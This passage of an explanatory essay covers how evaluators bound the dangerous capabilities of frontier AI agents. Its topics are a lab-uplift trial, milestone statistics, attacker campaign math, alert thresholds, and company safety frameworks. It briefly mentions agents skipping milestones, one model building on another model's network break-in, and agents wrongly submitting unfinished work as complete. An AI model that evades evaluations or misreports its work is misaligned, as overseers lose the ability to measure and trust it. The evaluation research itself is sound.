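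Some of the trial's results support this view. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may teach laboratory skills better than text. By the end, people with AI considered it less helpful than they had in the second week, while people without it had become more convinced that it would have helped.

Professional scientists seem to have a similar experience. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists for *AI in Science*, a study by Google with several universities. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week by using AI, but also a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, because the bottleneck had moved to later stages of research. In the Scientific American article *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall reports from the same study that AI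 isn't helping as much in the laboratory. But the scientists estimated their own time savings, and they already have the skills that a novice lacks.

The results for the separate tasks fit the explanation less well. Researchers had expected growing cells to be hard for novices because it takes tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the participants without AI succeeded. It is also the task in which AI seems to have helped most. In the DNA task, AI failed for a different reason. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list, and the models often recommended the wrong ones. Participants with AI ordered their first materials sooner than those without, but they were no more likely to order the right ones.

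In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) went through the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. They also report that models' advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. For example, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong DNA pieces and the wrong method for joining them, while a 2026 model recommended the right ones.

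Wrong advice from a model is a more worrying bottleneck than a lack of hands-on skill, because a new model can fix the advice without the user learning anything. Wrong advice also affects novices most, since they can't tell it from good advice. The 2025 result is therefore a poor guide to what novices could do with the models of late 2026.

Still, a novice may not be able to follow correct advice. Hand skills could be a second bottleneck that few participants got far enough to reach. The virus task provides weak evidence of this, since it was the only task in which slightly fewer people reached the milestone with AI than without it.

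The opposite view, that AI helps a little at every step, also has some support, since the AI group was ahead at almost all of them. If those gains are real and the people who reach the later steps can do them, the gains should multiply into a substantially higher chance of completing every step.

Repeating the trial with current models would help decide between these explanations. If wrong advice was the main obstacle, many more people with AI should now complete the DNA task, and more should finish all three. If hands-on skill is the next obstacle, the extra people who complete the DNA task should mostly get stuck producing the virus.

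## What can partial results say about the chance of finishing the whole task?

Claude Opus 4.6 failed all ten of its runs on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. A model that finishes 26% of the time would fail ten runs in a row about 5% of the time, because 0.74^10 is about 0.05. So ten failures rule out success rates above 26% with 95% confidence, but nothing lower. (The 31% in the earlier table is the top of a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end.)

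More runs lower this limit slowly. After N runs without a success, it is roughly 3/N, so reaching 1% takes 299 failed runs and reaching 0.1% takes about 3,000. At $85 a run, AISI's cost for Opus 4.6, those runs would cost about $25,000 and $255,000. Even 1% may not be low enough, since an attacker with 100 independent tries, each with a 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

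The failed runs still made progress. Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average, and evaluators would like to use this partial progress to better estimate its chance of finishing all 32.

### Testing the task in pieces

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed three ways to estimate a success rate that is too low to measure directly. They used each one only when the earlier methods had produced no successes.

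In the milestone method, evaluators divide the task into milestones that the agent must pass in order. For each milestone, they start the agent as if it had already passed the earlier ones and measure how often it passes. They then multiply these rates to estimate the chance of finishing the whole task. A person can prepare the starting states, or evaluators can copy them from runs in which the agent got that far.

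Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent has a 1 in 20 chance of passing each, so it finishes one run in 400. In 100 full runs, only about five get past the first milestone, and there is a 78% chance that none finishes. If evaluators instead do 100 runs from the start of each milestone, they can expect about five successes at each.

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, prove that N runs per milestone give an estimate that varies no more than one from N whole runs. As a share of the squared success rate S², the variances are approximately

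whole runs: (1/S − 1) / N

milestones: [(1/p1 − 1) + … + (1/pn − 1)] / N

In the example, these are 399/N and 38/N. With N at 100, the exact standard error falls from 0.50 to 0.16 percentage points, for a true rate of 0.25%. (The formula for milestones is an approximation, but the exact variance obeys the same inequality.)

If the agent never passes one of the milestones, the estimate is zero, which is no help. Phuong and colleagues then use expert best-of-N. At each point in the task, the model proposes several next actions. Evaluators sort them from the most to the least probable according to the model, and a human expert takes the first that seems to make progress. If that is proposal number i, they multiply the estimated success rate by

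1 / (i(i + 1))

The first proposal therefore halves the estimate, the second divides it by 6 and the third by 12. The multipliers, 1/(i(i + 1)), add up to 1 over all possible values of i, so they can serve as a probability distribution. Phuong and colleagues also express them as the amount of information the expert supplied, log2(i(i + 1)) bits.

In the last method, evaluators calculate the probability that the model would produce exactly the text of one correct solution written by a person. If the solution has 1,000 tokens and the model gives each a 99% probability, the result is about one in 23,000. The calculation leaves out every other correct solution, even one that differs only in a variable name. The result is therefore a lower limit on the success rate, possibly far below the true rate, whereas a decision about safety needs an upper limit.

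### Checking the estimates against real success rates

Højmark and colleagues tested the first two methods on ten tasks that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 could sometimes finish, so they could compare the estimates with actual results. They chose tasks in which each part depends on the one before, which favours the milestone method. In the scavenger hunt, for example, the agent opens a series of text files, each with a puzzle that leads to the next.

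They ran each task 100 times from the start and 100 times from each milestone, taking the milestone starting states from the agent's own successful runs. For the whole runs, the strict score required the right answer at every milestone, in order, while the ordinary score required only the right final answer.

| Task | Milestones | Strict success | Ordinary success | Milestone estimate (upper limit) | Expert best-of-N estimate |
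|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 2 | 1% | 3% | 0.1% (0.3%) | 0.8% |
| Debugging program | 2 | 30% | 40% | 36.4% (45.2%) | 5.0% |
| Marathon pace | 2 | 20% | 25% | 17.6% (23.2%) | 0.0% |
| Collatz sequence | 3 | 72% | 76% | 66.6% (75.3%) | 13.8% |
| Secret Santa | 3 | 38% | 48% | 31.7% (39.8%) | 1.7% |
| Scavenger hunt | 5 | 46% | 79% | 39.2% (47.7%) | 0.4% |
| Food sales | 2 | 73% | 95% | 76.9% (84.4%) | 5.5% |
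| Fibonacci square | 3 | 27% | 29% | 24.8% (32.8%) | 1.7% |
| Freon volume | 2 | 58% | 91% | 55.6% (64.9%) | 0.2% |
| Double then double | 8 | 96% | 96% | 95.2% (96.6%) | 0.4% |

The milestone estimates agree well with the strict scores, only one of which is above its upper limit. But seven of the ten ordinary scores are above their upper limits. Some are only slightly above, such as the Collatz task's 76% against a limit of 75.3%, and a rate measured in 100 runs can easily be several points off. The scores on the scavenger hunt and the freon task are much too far above their limits to be explained by sampling error.

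The milestone method counts only successes along the planned route, and agents often take another. In the scavenger hunt, 79 runs ended with the right answer, but only 46 of them had passed every milestone. The other 33 may have skipped a puzzle, guessed, or solved one without submitting the answer. An attack that skips a milestone does just as much harm, so the ordinary score is the one that matters for a dangerous capability evaluation.

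The method fits tasks that leave the agent little choice of route. For example, Phuong and colleagues asked agents to set up a Bitcoin wallet, and an agent can hardly generate an address before creating the wallet. The method fits less well for fixing several bugs in a program, because the agent can start with any of them.

The method's largest relative error was on the task with the lowest success rate, the kind of task it is meant for. The agent finished the agent-script task in 3 of 100 runs, and this 3% success rate was 30 times the estimate of 0.1%. Only seven runs had passed the first milestone, all with poor solutions, and attempts at the second milestone started from those solutions. Changing only the starting solution, to one written by a human, raised the estimate about 40-fold, to 4.3%.

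Expert best-of-N did far worse and underestimated the success rate on every task. Its estimates averaged 3%, while the agents succeeded 58% of the time. On "double then double", in which the agent repeatedly doubles a number, it estimated 0.4% for an agent that succeeded 96% of the time. That estimate is 1/2^8, which the method gives when an expert accepts the model's first proposal at all eight steps. Højmark and colleagues left out guided runs that failed, which can only have raised the estimates.

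The expert steers the model towards rare successes. This is a legitimate way to study them, known as importance sampling, if evaluators correct for the steering afterwards. The correction factor for each choice should be its probability without the expert divided by its probability with the expert. When nearly every proposal would work, that factor should be close to 1, but the method never uses one higher than 1/2.

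A conversion table can't correct these estimates, because an easy task can get the same score as a very hard one. Adding ten trivial steps to an easy task, such as printing "hello world", lowers the estimate at least 1,000-fold but hardly changes the real success rate. It might work better for the expert to use the share of proposals that would make progress as the step's success rate, though experts may overlook unusual routes.

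Højmark and colleagues recommend borrowing methods for studying rare events from engineering and physics. Two 2026 papers have since done so for language models. One of them, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, uses subset simulation, which also multiplies conditional probabilities but chooses its intermediate levels from the data. For instance, a tester might keep the most extreme tenth of the samples, generate new ones from those, and repeat. Reaching the target after four rounds would imply a probability of about 0.1^4, or one in 10,000.

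*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a related method, adaptive multilevel splitting, and reports fewer estimates of zero than with other methods. It also proposes a way to score estimates that can penalise underestimates more than overestimates, which suits safety work. To apply either method to an attack, evaluators would need a measure of progress that is fair to every route, which is the same difficulty as with milestones.

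### How much do forty failures rule out?

An attacker can usually try more than once. A campaign is a series of up to B attempts at the same task, and it succeeds if any attempt does. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) ask what evaluators can conclude about a campaign when the agent has failed every test at every milestone, a result they call a clean sheet.

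Their example is a task called "Implement paper" from Phuong and colleagues' evaluation. It had four milestones, and Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten runs at every milestone.

Ten failures in ten attempts at a single milestone are compatible with a success rate of up to 31%, at 97.5% confidence. Multiplying four rates of 31% would give an upper limit of about one in 110 for the whole task. This limit is needlessly high, because if all four rates were really 31%, ten failures at every milestone would happen less than once in two million evaluations.

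Combining all forty results gives a better upper limit on the chance of passing all four milestones in a row. If every milestone has the same success rate p, the chance of forty failures is (1 − p)^40, which is 2.5% when p is 8.8%. Unequal rates that make forty failures just as likely have a smaller product, so the upper limit is 0.088^4, or about one in 16,600.

Without milestones, 40 failed whole runs would have shown only that the success rate was below 8.8%. Evaluators would need about 61,000 such runs to lower that limit to one in 16,600. Using milestones greatly reduces the number of runs needed, but this depends on the assumption that the four probabilities can be multiplied.

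Phuong and colleagues had reported a limit of one in 2,700 for the same results. Their limit is Bayesian and starts by assuming that every success rate between 0% and 100% is equally likely at each milestone. The two limits measure different things, so they don't have to match.

### What does a failed attempt cost the attacker?

To extend results from one run to a campaign, evaluators have to know how much progress remains after a failure. Below, an attempt is one try at one milestone, and p is small and the same at all n milestones.

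If every failure sends the attacker back to the start, the campaign succeeds only with n successes in a row. In B attempts, there are B − n + 1 places where such a streak could begin, and each has a p^n chance of being one. Adding these chances gives an upper limit on the chance of success, which for large B is about

B × p^n

If the attacker keeps all progress, the n successes can come at any point during the campaign. The number of ways to place them among B attempts is roughly B^n/n!, so the chance of success is about

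(B × p)^n / n!

Doubling the budget doubles the chance of finishing the task in the first case. In the second case, as long as the chance is still small, doubling the budget multiplies it by 16 when there are four milestones.

The next table applies this to the forty failures and gives the highest chance of completing the task that is compatible with them at 97.5% confidence. The middle column is for an attacker who loses progress within each half of the task but keeps the first half once it is done.

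| Attempts | All progress lost | First half saved | All progress kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04% | 0.15% | 0.8% |
| 20 | 0.09% | 0.7% | 9% |
| 50 | 0.3% | 5% | 65% |
| 169 | 0.9% | 34% | over 99.9% |

Suppose a developer wants to keep the risk below 1%. If failures erase all progress, the forty tests are enough to cover a campaign of 169 attempts (185 with a more exact, computer-assisted calculation). If progress is kept, they cover only ten attempts. Covering 169 would then take about 190 failures at each milestone instead of ten.

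The gap widens with larger budgets. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how many failed tests are needed to show that a million attempts at four milestones have at most a one in 10,000 chance of success. They find that it takes about 1,200 tests if all progress is lost and about 16 million if it is kept.

Whether a failed attacker has to start again depends on the attack. An intruder who is thrown out of a network may have to, unless they kept a hidden foothold. A laboratory worker who spoils one stage may still have material left from the previous stage. RAND saw one model build on another's earlier break-in, so an attacker may even be able to use progress that someone else made. AISI restores its ranges between runs, so repeated runs there represent an attacker who loses all progress between attempts.

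### Are prepared states as easy as the agent's own?

All of these limits depend on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, which is that an agent's chance of passing a milestone in a real campaign is never higher than its chance from the prepared state. The forty failures can't show whether this assumption holds, because those attempts all began from prepared states.

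Evidence from software engineering suggests that prepared states are usually easier. In *ChainSWE*, Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 100 chains of related bugs from real Python projects, most of them three bugs long. The models solved 58.9% of bugs when the earlier bugs already had correct fixes, but 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier fixes.

That large drop made little difference to the chance of finishing. Models solved every bug in 20.0% of chains when they started each bug from a correct state, and in 17.0% when they worked continuously. Most of the drop probably came in chains where the model had already got an earlier bug wrong. Those chains had already failed, so further errors couldn't lower the share of chains completed. Multiplying the rates from prepared states, 0.589^3, gives 20%, which is close to the 17.0% for continuous work but a little too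 high.

*SWE-Milestone* (2026) found a similar drop on larger programming projects. The best agent scored 38% when it developed a program continuously. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) puts scores at about 80% or higher when agents start from a correct state. But these scores include partial credit and cover milestones that come after earlier failures, so they too may exaggerate the effect on finishing.

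Agents also have trouble with work that looks finished but isn't. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) started five agents from programs that another agent had wrongly submitted as complete. On DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, the typical program already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests, but the agents' success rates were 21 to 54 percentage points lower than when they started from scratch. In most failed runs, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the beginning.

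If prepared states are easier, multiplying the milestone rates overestimates the chance of finishing by the planned route, and an upper limit based on them is safe. However, a prepared state may leave out things an agent would have learned on the way, such as where it found a password or which tools failed. Continuing from that state could then be harder than continuing from the same point after reaching it itself. In one of Jin and colleagues' set-ups, GPT-5.5 completed 25 chains when it worked continuously and 23 from correct states. The difference is too small to mean much, but they suggest that a correct earlier fix can leave behind useful context.

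The assumption also has to hold at every point in a campaign, not just on average. It fails when many successes share a single cause, such as a prompt that stops the agent from refusing, and the true chance of finishing can then be far higher than the product. It also fails when an agent improves with each attempt or finds a way around a milestone. Højmark and colleagues' results show that finding ways around milestones is common.

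### Which milestones need the most tests?

If the agent sometimes passes each milestone, the hardest ones need the most tests. An error of a few points matters little when the success rate is 90%, but it can double the final estimate when the rate is 5%. For a fixed total number of tests, the milestone formula gives the smallest variance when the number of tests at each milestone is proportional to √((1 − p)/p), where p is its success rate. A milestone with a 5% rate should therefore get about 13 times as many tests as one with a 90% rate. Evaluators can estimate the rates roughly with a small pilot, then do fresh runs for the final estimate.

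If the agent never passes any milestone, evaluators should choose which milestones to test further based on where the attacker can save progress. Suppose any failure in the first three milestones sends the attacker back to the start, but the attacker can save progress before the fourth. With a 5% success rate at each milestone and 400 attempts, the attacker would almost certainly pass the fourth milestone after reaching it, but would have only about a 5% chance of getting through the first three. Evaluators would therefore learn almost nothing about the campaign from further tests of the fourth milestone.

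Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that, for very small risks, the most efficient plan divides nearly all the tests equally among the milestones in the blocks that remain hard. Evaluators must choose the plan before they see the results. If they drop a milestone because the agent has just passed it, the stated confidence no longer holds.

### When to run the whole task

Whole runs are better than partial results for estimating the chance of finishing when the agent succeeds often enough for its successes to be counted. At a 30% success rate, 100 whole runs give a standard error of under five percentage points, and they include every route, retry and shortcut the agent finds. Whole runs are also better when the task has no natural order, because any list of milestones would leave out many successful runs.

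Even when success is rare, evaluators should do some whole runs to check the product. Peng and colleagues propose comparing the two with what they call the horizon residual:

residual = ln(success predicted from milestones / success in whole runs)

If an agent completes each of four repairs 80% of the time from prepared states, its predicted completion rate for whole runs is 0.8^4, or 41%. If it finishes only 10%, the residual is 1.41, which means it finishes about a quarter as many runs as predicted. In Højmark and colleagues' scavenger hunt, the residual is −0.70 because the agent finished twice as often as predicted. Negative residuals are the dangerous kind because evaluators who rely on milestones would underestimate the agent.

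A residual based on few successes is too imprecise to mean much. With 100 runs at each of the four milestones and ten successes in 100 whole runs, the agent's success rate is below the prediction by a factor of between about 2 and 8, at 95% confidence. With one success in ten whole runs, the range extends from a factor of 27 below the prediction to above it. With no successes, evaluators can't calculate the residual.

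The residual also doesn't show what caused it. Peng and colleagues suggest changing one thing at a time, for example by clearing the agent's history or repairing its earlier work, and measuring whether the gap closes.

### What evaluators should report

A reader can check an estimate only if evaluators publish the number of runs and successes at each milestone and for the whole task. Zero successes in 10 runs and zero in 1,000 both give an estimate of zero, but the upper limit is much higher for 10 runs. Evaluators should also state how many attempts they assume the attacker gets and what the attacker loses after a failure. For "Implement paper", a claim that the risk is below 1% would mean little without stating whether it assumes 169 attempts or ten.

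The starting states need a description too. Peng and colleagues ask evaluators to record how much of the earlier work the agent can see and what they tell it about the next goal. A list of milestones can reveal the plan, and working out that plan may be the hardest part of the task.

Token budgets matter for the same reason. If AISI started an agent at each of the 32 steps of The Last Ones with 100 million tokens each time, the agent would have up to 3.2 billion tokens for a task it normally has to complete with 100 million. Peng and colleagues recommend testing both with equal budgets per stage and with the same total budget as a whole run.

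When successes are rare, scoring errors can outnumber them. Peng and colleagues cite an audit in which reviewers disagreed with 1.4% of results from tests written for the benchmark, but 32.4% of results from tests taken from existing projects. If an agent succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, even a scorer that wrongly passes only 1% of failures would report about ten false successes for every real one.

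Evaluators should also report how many runs reached the point they wanted to test. In *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), most of Gemini 2.5 Flash's runs on a security task never found the information the model was supposed to reuse later. Those runs made the model seem bad at reusing information, even though they didn't test that ability.

Finally, the choice of milestones is partly arbitrary. Peng and colleagues recommend that evaluators choose several reasonable ways to divide the task in advance and repeat the calculation for each. If some results show the agent doing better than predicted and others worse, evaluators should publish the whole range without concluding which is right.

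## Where should evaluators set their thresholds?

Someone has to decide how high a success rate is too high, preferably before seeing the result, because even a well-reported estimate doesn't determine what a developer should do.

### What a threshold has to specify

Evaluators can't test a threshold like "the model can take over a company network" because it leaves out which network, how often the model has to succeed, and what resources it gets. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview took over AISI's undefended network in 6 of 10 runs, but whether that meets the threshold depends on those details. The next table adds them, using example numbers, to make the threshold testable.

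| Component | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Take over a network of 20 machines with automatic defences, starting from outside |
| Success rate | A 50% chance that at least one attempt succeeds |
| Attempts | 100, each starting from scratch |
| Computing budget | 100 million tokens per attempt |
| Human help | None after the first instruction |
| Confidence | Counts as crossed unless tests rule it out with 95% confidence |

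Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on test conditions that the threshold doesn't specify. In AISI's illustration, one model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, so it exceeds a 10% threshold only with the larger budget. Human help can matter even more. A person and a model that each finish a task 9% of the time alone can finish it 81% of the time together if they are good at different steps.

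How evaluators treat an unproven capability determines who bears the burden of proof. When all ten runs fail, the success rate could still be as high as 26%, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit. If an unproven capability counts as absent, a developer can stay below the threshold by testing very little. If it counts as present, the developer has to keep testing until the upper limit falls below the threshold.

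Real thresholds leave most of these rows blank. OpenAI's High threshold for biology specifies the user (a novice), the product (a known threat) and the comparison (the tools of 2021), but not a success rate or a number of attempts. In Active Site's trial, 5% of novices with AI completed the three core laboratory tasks. If 5% of novices could make a real weapon with a model's help, it would be unclear whether the model "enables" novices to make one. Any one novice would probably fail, but if 1,000 tried, about 50 would succeed.

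### Success rates for measurement and for harm

METR reports 50% time horizons because a run is most informative when its outcome is hardest to guess. Suppose a model follows METR's logistic curve with β at 0.73. A hundred runs on tasks it solves half the time would locate its horizon to within a factor of about 1.3 (one standard error), compared with a factor of about four for tasks it solves 1% of the time. This makes 50% a good success rate for measuring the horizon, but it has no bearing on what success rate would be dangerous.

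An attacker who can try repeatedly needs a success rate of much less than 50% per attempt to have an even chance of succeeding at least once. The table gives this rate, assuming that attempts are independent and all progress is lost after each failure. The costs use AISI's figure of $85 for a long run with Claude Opus 4.6.

| Attempts | Success rate needed per attempt | Cost of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
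| 1 | 50% | $85 |
| 10 | 6.7% | $850 |
| 100 | 0.7% | $8,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.07% | $85,000 |

Failures may also have consequences. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and q the chance that a failed attempt ends the campaign, for example because the police arrest the attacker. Each attempt then ends in success, in the end of the campaign, or in another try. With no other limit on the number of attempts, the chance of ever succeeding is

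s / (s + q(1 − s))

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (s), an attacker who never gets caught is certain to succeed eventually. If one failure in 100 ends the campaign, the chance of eventual success is 50%. It falls to 9% if one failure in ten ends the campaign, and to 2% if half do.

A criminal who runs agents against thousands of companies from a safe country has a q close to zero, so a 1% success rate is already serious. Someone making a weapon in a laboratory uses up materials with each failure and may attract attention or get hurt. Evaluators can therefore set a somewhat higher threshold per attempt for weapons, although a single success could do far more damage.

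### How quickly does a low success rate rise?

A 1% success rate might not worry a developer if it stayed at 1%. With a constant hazard, though, each doubling of the time horizon turns the success rate into its square root, so after d doublings it is

S_new = S^(1/2^d)

A Weibull curve gives S^(1/2^(κd)). A logistic curve multiplies the odds of success by 2^(βd). Starting from 1%, they give very different results:

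| Doublings of the horizon | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Logistic, β = 0.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 32% | 13% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 56% | 27% | 4.4% |

At four months per doubling, the last row is a year away. By then, an attack that succeeds 1% of the time today will succeed either more than half the time or only 5% of the time, depending on the curve. METR's data fit the two right-hand columns better, but a single attack could still have a constant hazard.

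### How early must an alert threshold sit?

An alert threshold has to leave time to act. Suppose a model passes it the day after a test. Nobody notices until the next test, T months later, and the developer then needs L months to build the safeguards. If the horizon doubles every D months, it will have doubled

d = (T + L) / D

times before the safeguards are ready. To keep success at or below c until then, the developer has to act on a success rate no higher than a. With a constant hazard,

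a = c^(2^d)

The next table gives a for c = 10% and D = 4 months.

| Delay (T + L) | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Logistic, β = 0.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 3.9% | 5.9% | 7.9% |
| 4 months | 1% | 3.0% | 6.3% |
| 8 months | 0.01% | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| 12 months | 1 in 100 million | 0.03% | 2.4% |

A developer that tests every four months and needs another four to build safeguards would have to detect a success rate somewhere between 0.01% and 3.9%. Ruling out a rate of 0.01% takes about 30,000 runs with no successes, or about $2.5 million at $85 per run. Ruling out a rate of one in 100 million with whole runs is impractical.

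Shortening the task requires much less testing than lowering the success-rate threshold. On all three curves, success depends only on t/h, the ratio of the task's length to the horizon, so doubling the horizon has the same effect as halving the task. If a model completes 10% of five-hour tasks today, it will complete 10% of 20-hour tasks after two doublings, whichever curve is right. With an eight-month delay, evaluators can therefore set the alert for a 20-hour attack at 10% success on five-hour tasks of the same kind. Twenty-nine runs without a success are enough to rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence.

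The five-hour tasks need to be of the same kind as the 20-hour attack. If the attack has a bottleneck step that none of them contains, such as planning the whole operation, they are weak evidence of whether a model can complete it. GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of AISI's long self-contained tasks but finished The Last Ones in only 3 of 10 runs, so an alarm based on the shorter tasks would have come too early. An alarm could also come too late if a model finds a shortcut that exists only in the full attack.

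The calculation also assumes a steady doubling time. If progress is twice as fast, eight months contain four doublings instead of two, and the alert task needs to be an hour and a quarter long instead of five hours. On cautious assumptions, GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol by 2.8 doublings in less than five months on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range. A four-month doubling time allows for only 1.25 doublings in that period, so an alert task based on it would have been almost three times too long.

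A developer can set its alert later if it will halt training as soon as the alert sounds and not release the model. L then no longer matters, because the model doesn't improve while the team builds the safeguards. This doesn't work for a model that is already public, since users can keep finding better tools and spending more on each attempt.

### What companies and the EU do now

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each one required, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 also included a margin, though not a numerical one. It allowed Anthropic to deploy a model under its ordinary safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far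 away" from the thresholds.

In February, Anthropic (2026) introduced version 3.0 of its policy as a voluntary framework and dropped the unconditional promise to pause. *Section 2*, an online summary of part of Claude Mythos Preview's system card, explains that the new policy puts less emphasis on ruling a capability in or out and more on assessing the overall risk. Anthropic now also publishes regular reports on the combined risk from all its models.

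Anthropic has kept changing its thresholds. It says version 3.3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2026, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, the fifth version in less than five months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes changes to the thresholds for novel weapons and for automating AI research. Frequent revision lets a company correct a badly drawn threshold, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a model has crossed the original one.

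For biology and chemistry, Anthropic uses two levels of uplift. CB-1 is significant help with known weapons for people with basic technical training, and CB-2 is help with novel weapons that could do far more damage. Both describe a whole outcome that Anthropic can't test, so it combines many partial tests with expert opinion.

Anthropic had teams of experts use Mythos 5.2 on difficult research problems for 16 hours, and graders scored their reports. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. In one of the two scenarios, 13 of the 16 participants said they couldn't have done the task in the time available without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached CB-2.

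In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with that decision but complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes". He wants to know what higher number would have crossed the threshold. He also doubts that this method would notice when someone finds a way around the model's weaknesses.

His complaint seems right to me about accountability, since nobody can check a decision against a threshold that was never set. But if Anthropic had set the threshold at ten working days saved, Mythos 5.2 would have crossed it with plans that the graders thought would hardly work. Anthropic could easily have stated a combined rule in advance, with numbers for both time saved and feasibility.

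OpenAI's thresholds mix whole tasks with single skills. In the April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, a model is High in cybersecurity if it automates complete operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or if it automates finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities. OpenAI first runs automated tests that stand in for the capability, and it sets a score on each as a warning sign. Deeper studies with experts follow, and then the company's leaders decide.

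OpenAI has sometimes acted without waiting for proof that a model had reached a threshold. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk*, reported that the company was planning on the assumption that new models could reach the High level. This assumption works as a very early alert threshold, and it removes the risk of noticing too late that a model is High. It doesn't help with the next threshold, Critical, which OpenAI found in August 2026 that Astra might already have reached.

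OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties under the EU AI Act and California's law. OpenAI (2026) says the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its approach. The two frameworks can define catastrophic risk differently, and only the governance framework depends on legal limits on training computation, so a model might fall under one and not the other.

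After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI started rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. Its newer publications rely less on recognising when a model becomes dangerous. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration.

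OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, ties safeguards to the stages of a model's life. Models in training run in sealed environments without live internet access, and OpenAI reviews each model before staff can use it and again before release. The containment is in place before anyone knows what the model can do, and having some of the safeguards built in advance shortens L in the formula.

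Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework explicitly calls for early-warning tests with alert thresholds. A model that reaches an alert threshold may reach the capability threshold before the next round of testing. Under the first version of the framework, in 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind judged that the model was still below the capability threshold, but began testing more often and sped up its work on safeguards. These early-warning tests mostly measure separate skills, so they can warn evaluators before a model completes any whole attack. However, a model that scores well on separate skills may never be able to combine them into a whole attack.

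An alert that covers only the time until the next test (T) leaves out the time needed to build safeguards (L). If Google DeepMind tests every three months and needs six more to build safeguards, an alert designed to give three months' warning would come six months late. The company can avoid this by starting on the safeguards before the alert or by holding the model back.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets developers set their own thresholds but lists what to consider. A developer that signs the code has to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that its model hasn't reached, and add a safety margin. The margin should allow for improvements after the test, tests that don't bring out a model's full ability, and people getting around safeguards. It must be appropriate to the risk, but the code doesn't specify its size. A developer could meet the requirement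 for measurable tiers by publishing its T, L and D, which would at least let regulators check the arithmetic.

| Rules | What the threshold describes | Main evidence | Allowance for delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A whole outcome, such as making a weapon with the model's help | Expert judgement of many partial tests | Decided case by case |
| OpenAI | Whole operations or key skills | Stand-in tests, then a decision by company leaders | Sometimes assumes the threshold is crossed |
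| Google DeepMind | Help that a model gives an attacker | Tests of separate skills, then judgement | Alert threshold for the time until the next test |
| EU code of practice | Tiers that each developer defines | Mostly the developer's choice | A safety margin with no fixed size |

### When tests no longer set an upper limit

All of these rules need evidence that a model is still below some threshold, and a test can provide it only if the model fails often enough. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. If a policy had set its threshold at 40 hours, METR couldn't have said whether the model was above or below it.

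In June 2026, METR tried to quickly set an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's capabilities by running the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR concluded that these tasks couldn't set an upper limit. To set one by testing alone, METR would need more hard tasks, which are slow and expensive to make.

METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. One reason was that the model had sometimes misread subtle instructions and had chosen poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR also relied on the trend from earlier models and a little information from Anthropic. It said that a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

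By September, the developer's information had become the main evidence. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied primarily on a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee, scores that Anthropic supplied for 212 benchmarks, and its existing knowledge of earlier models. METR supplemented this evidence with its own tests over ten working days. In one, the model had to do open-ended research and write a report. Another was a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget, and a third tested reasoning about concepts.

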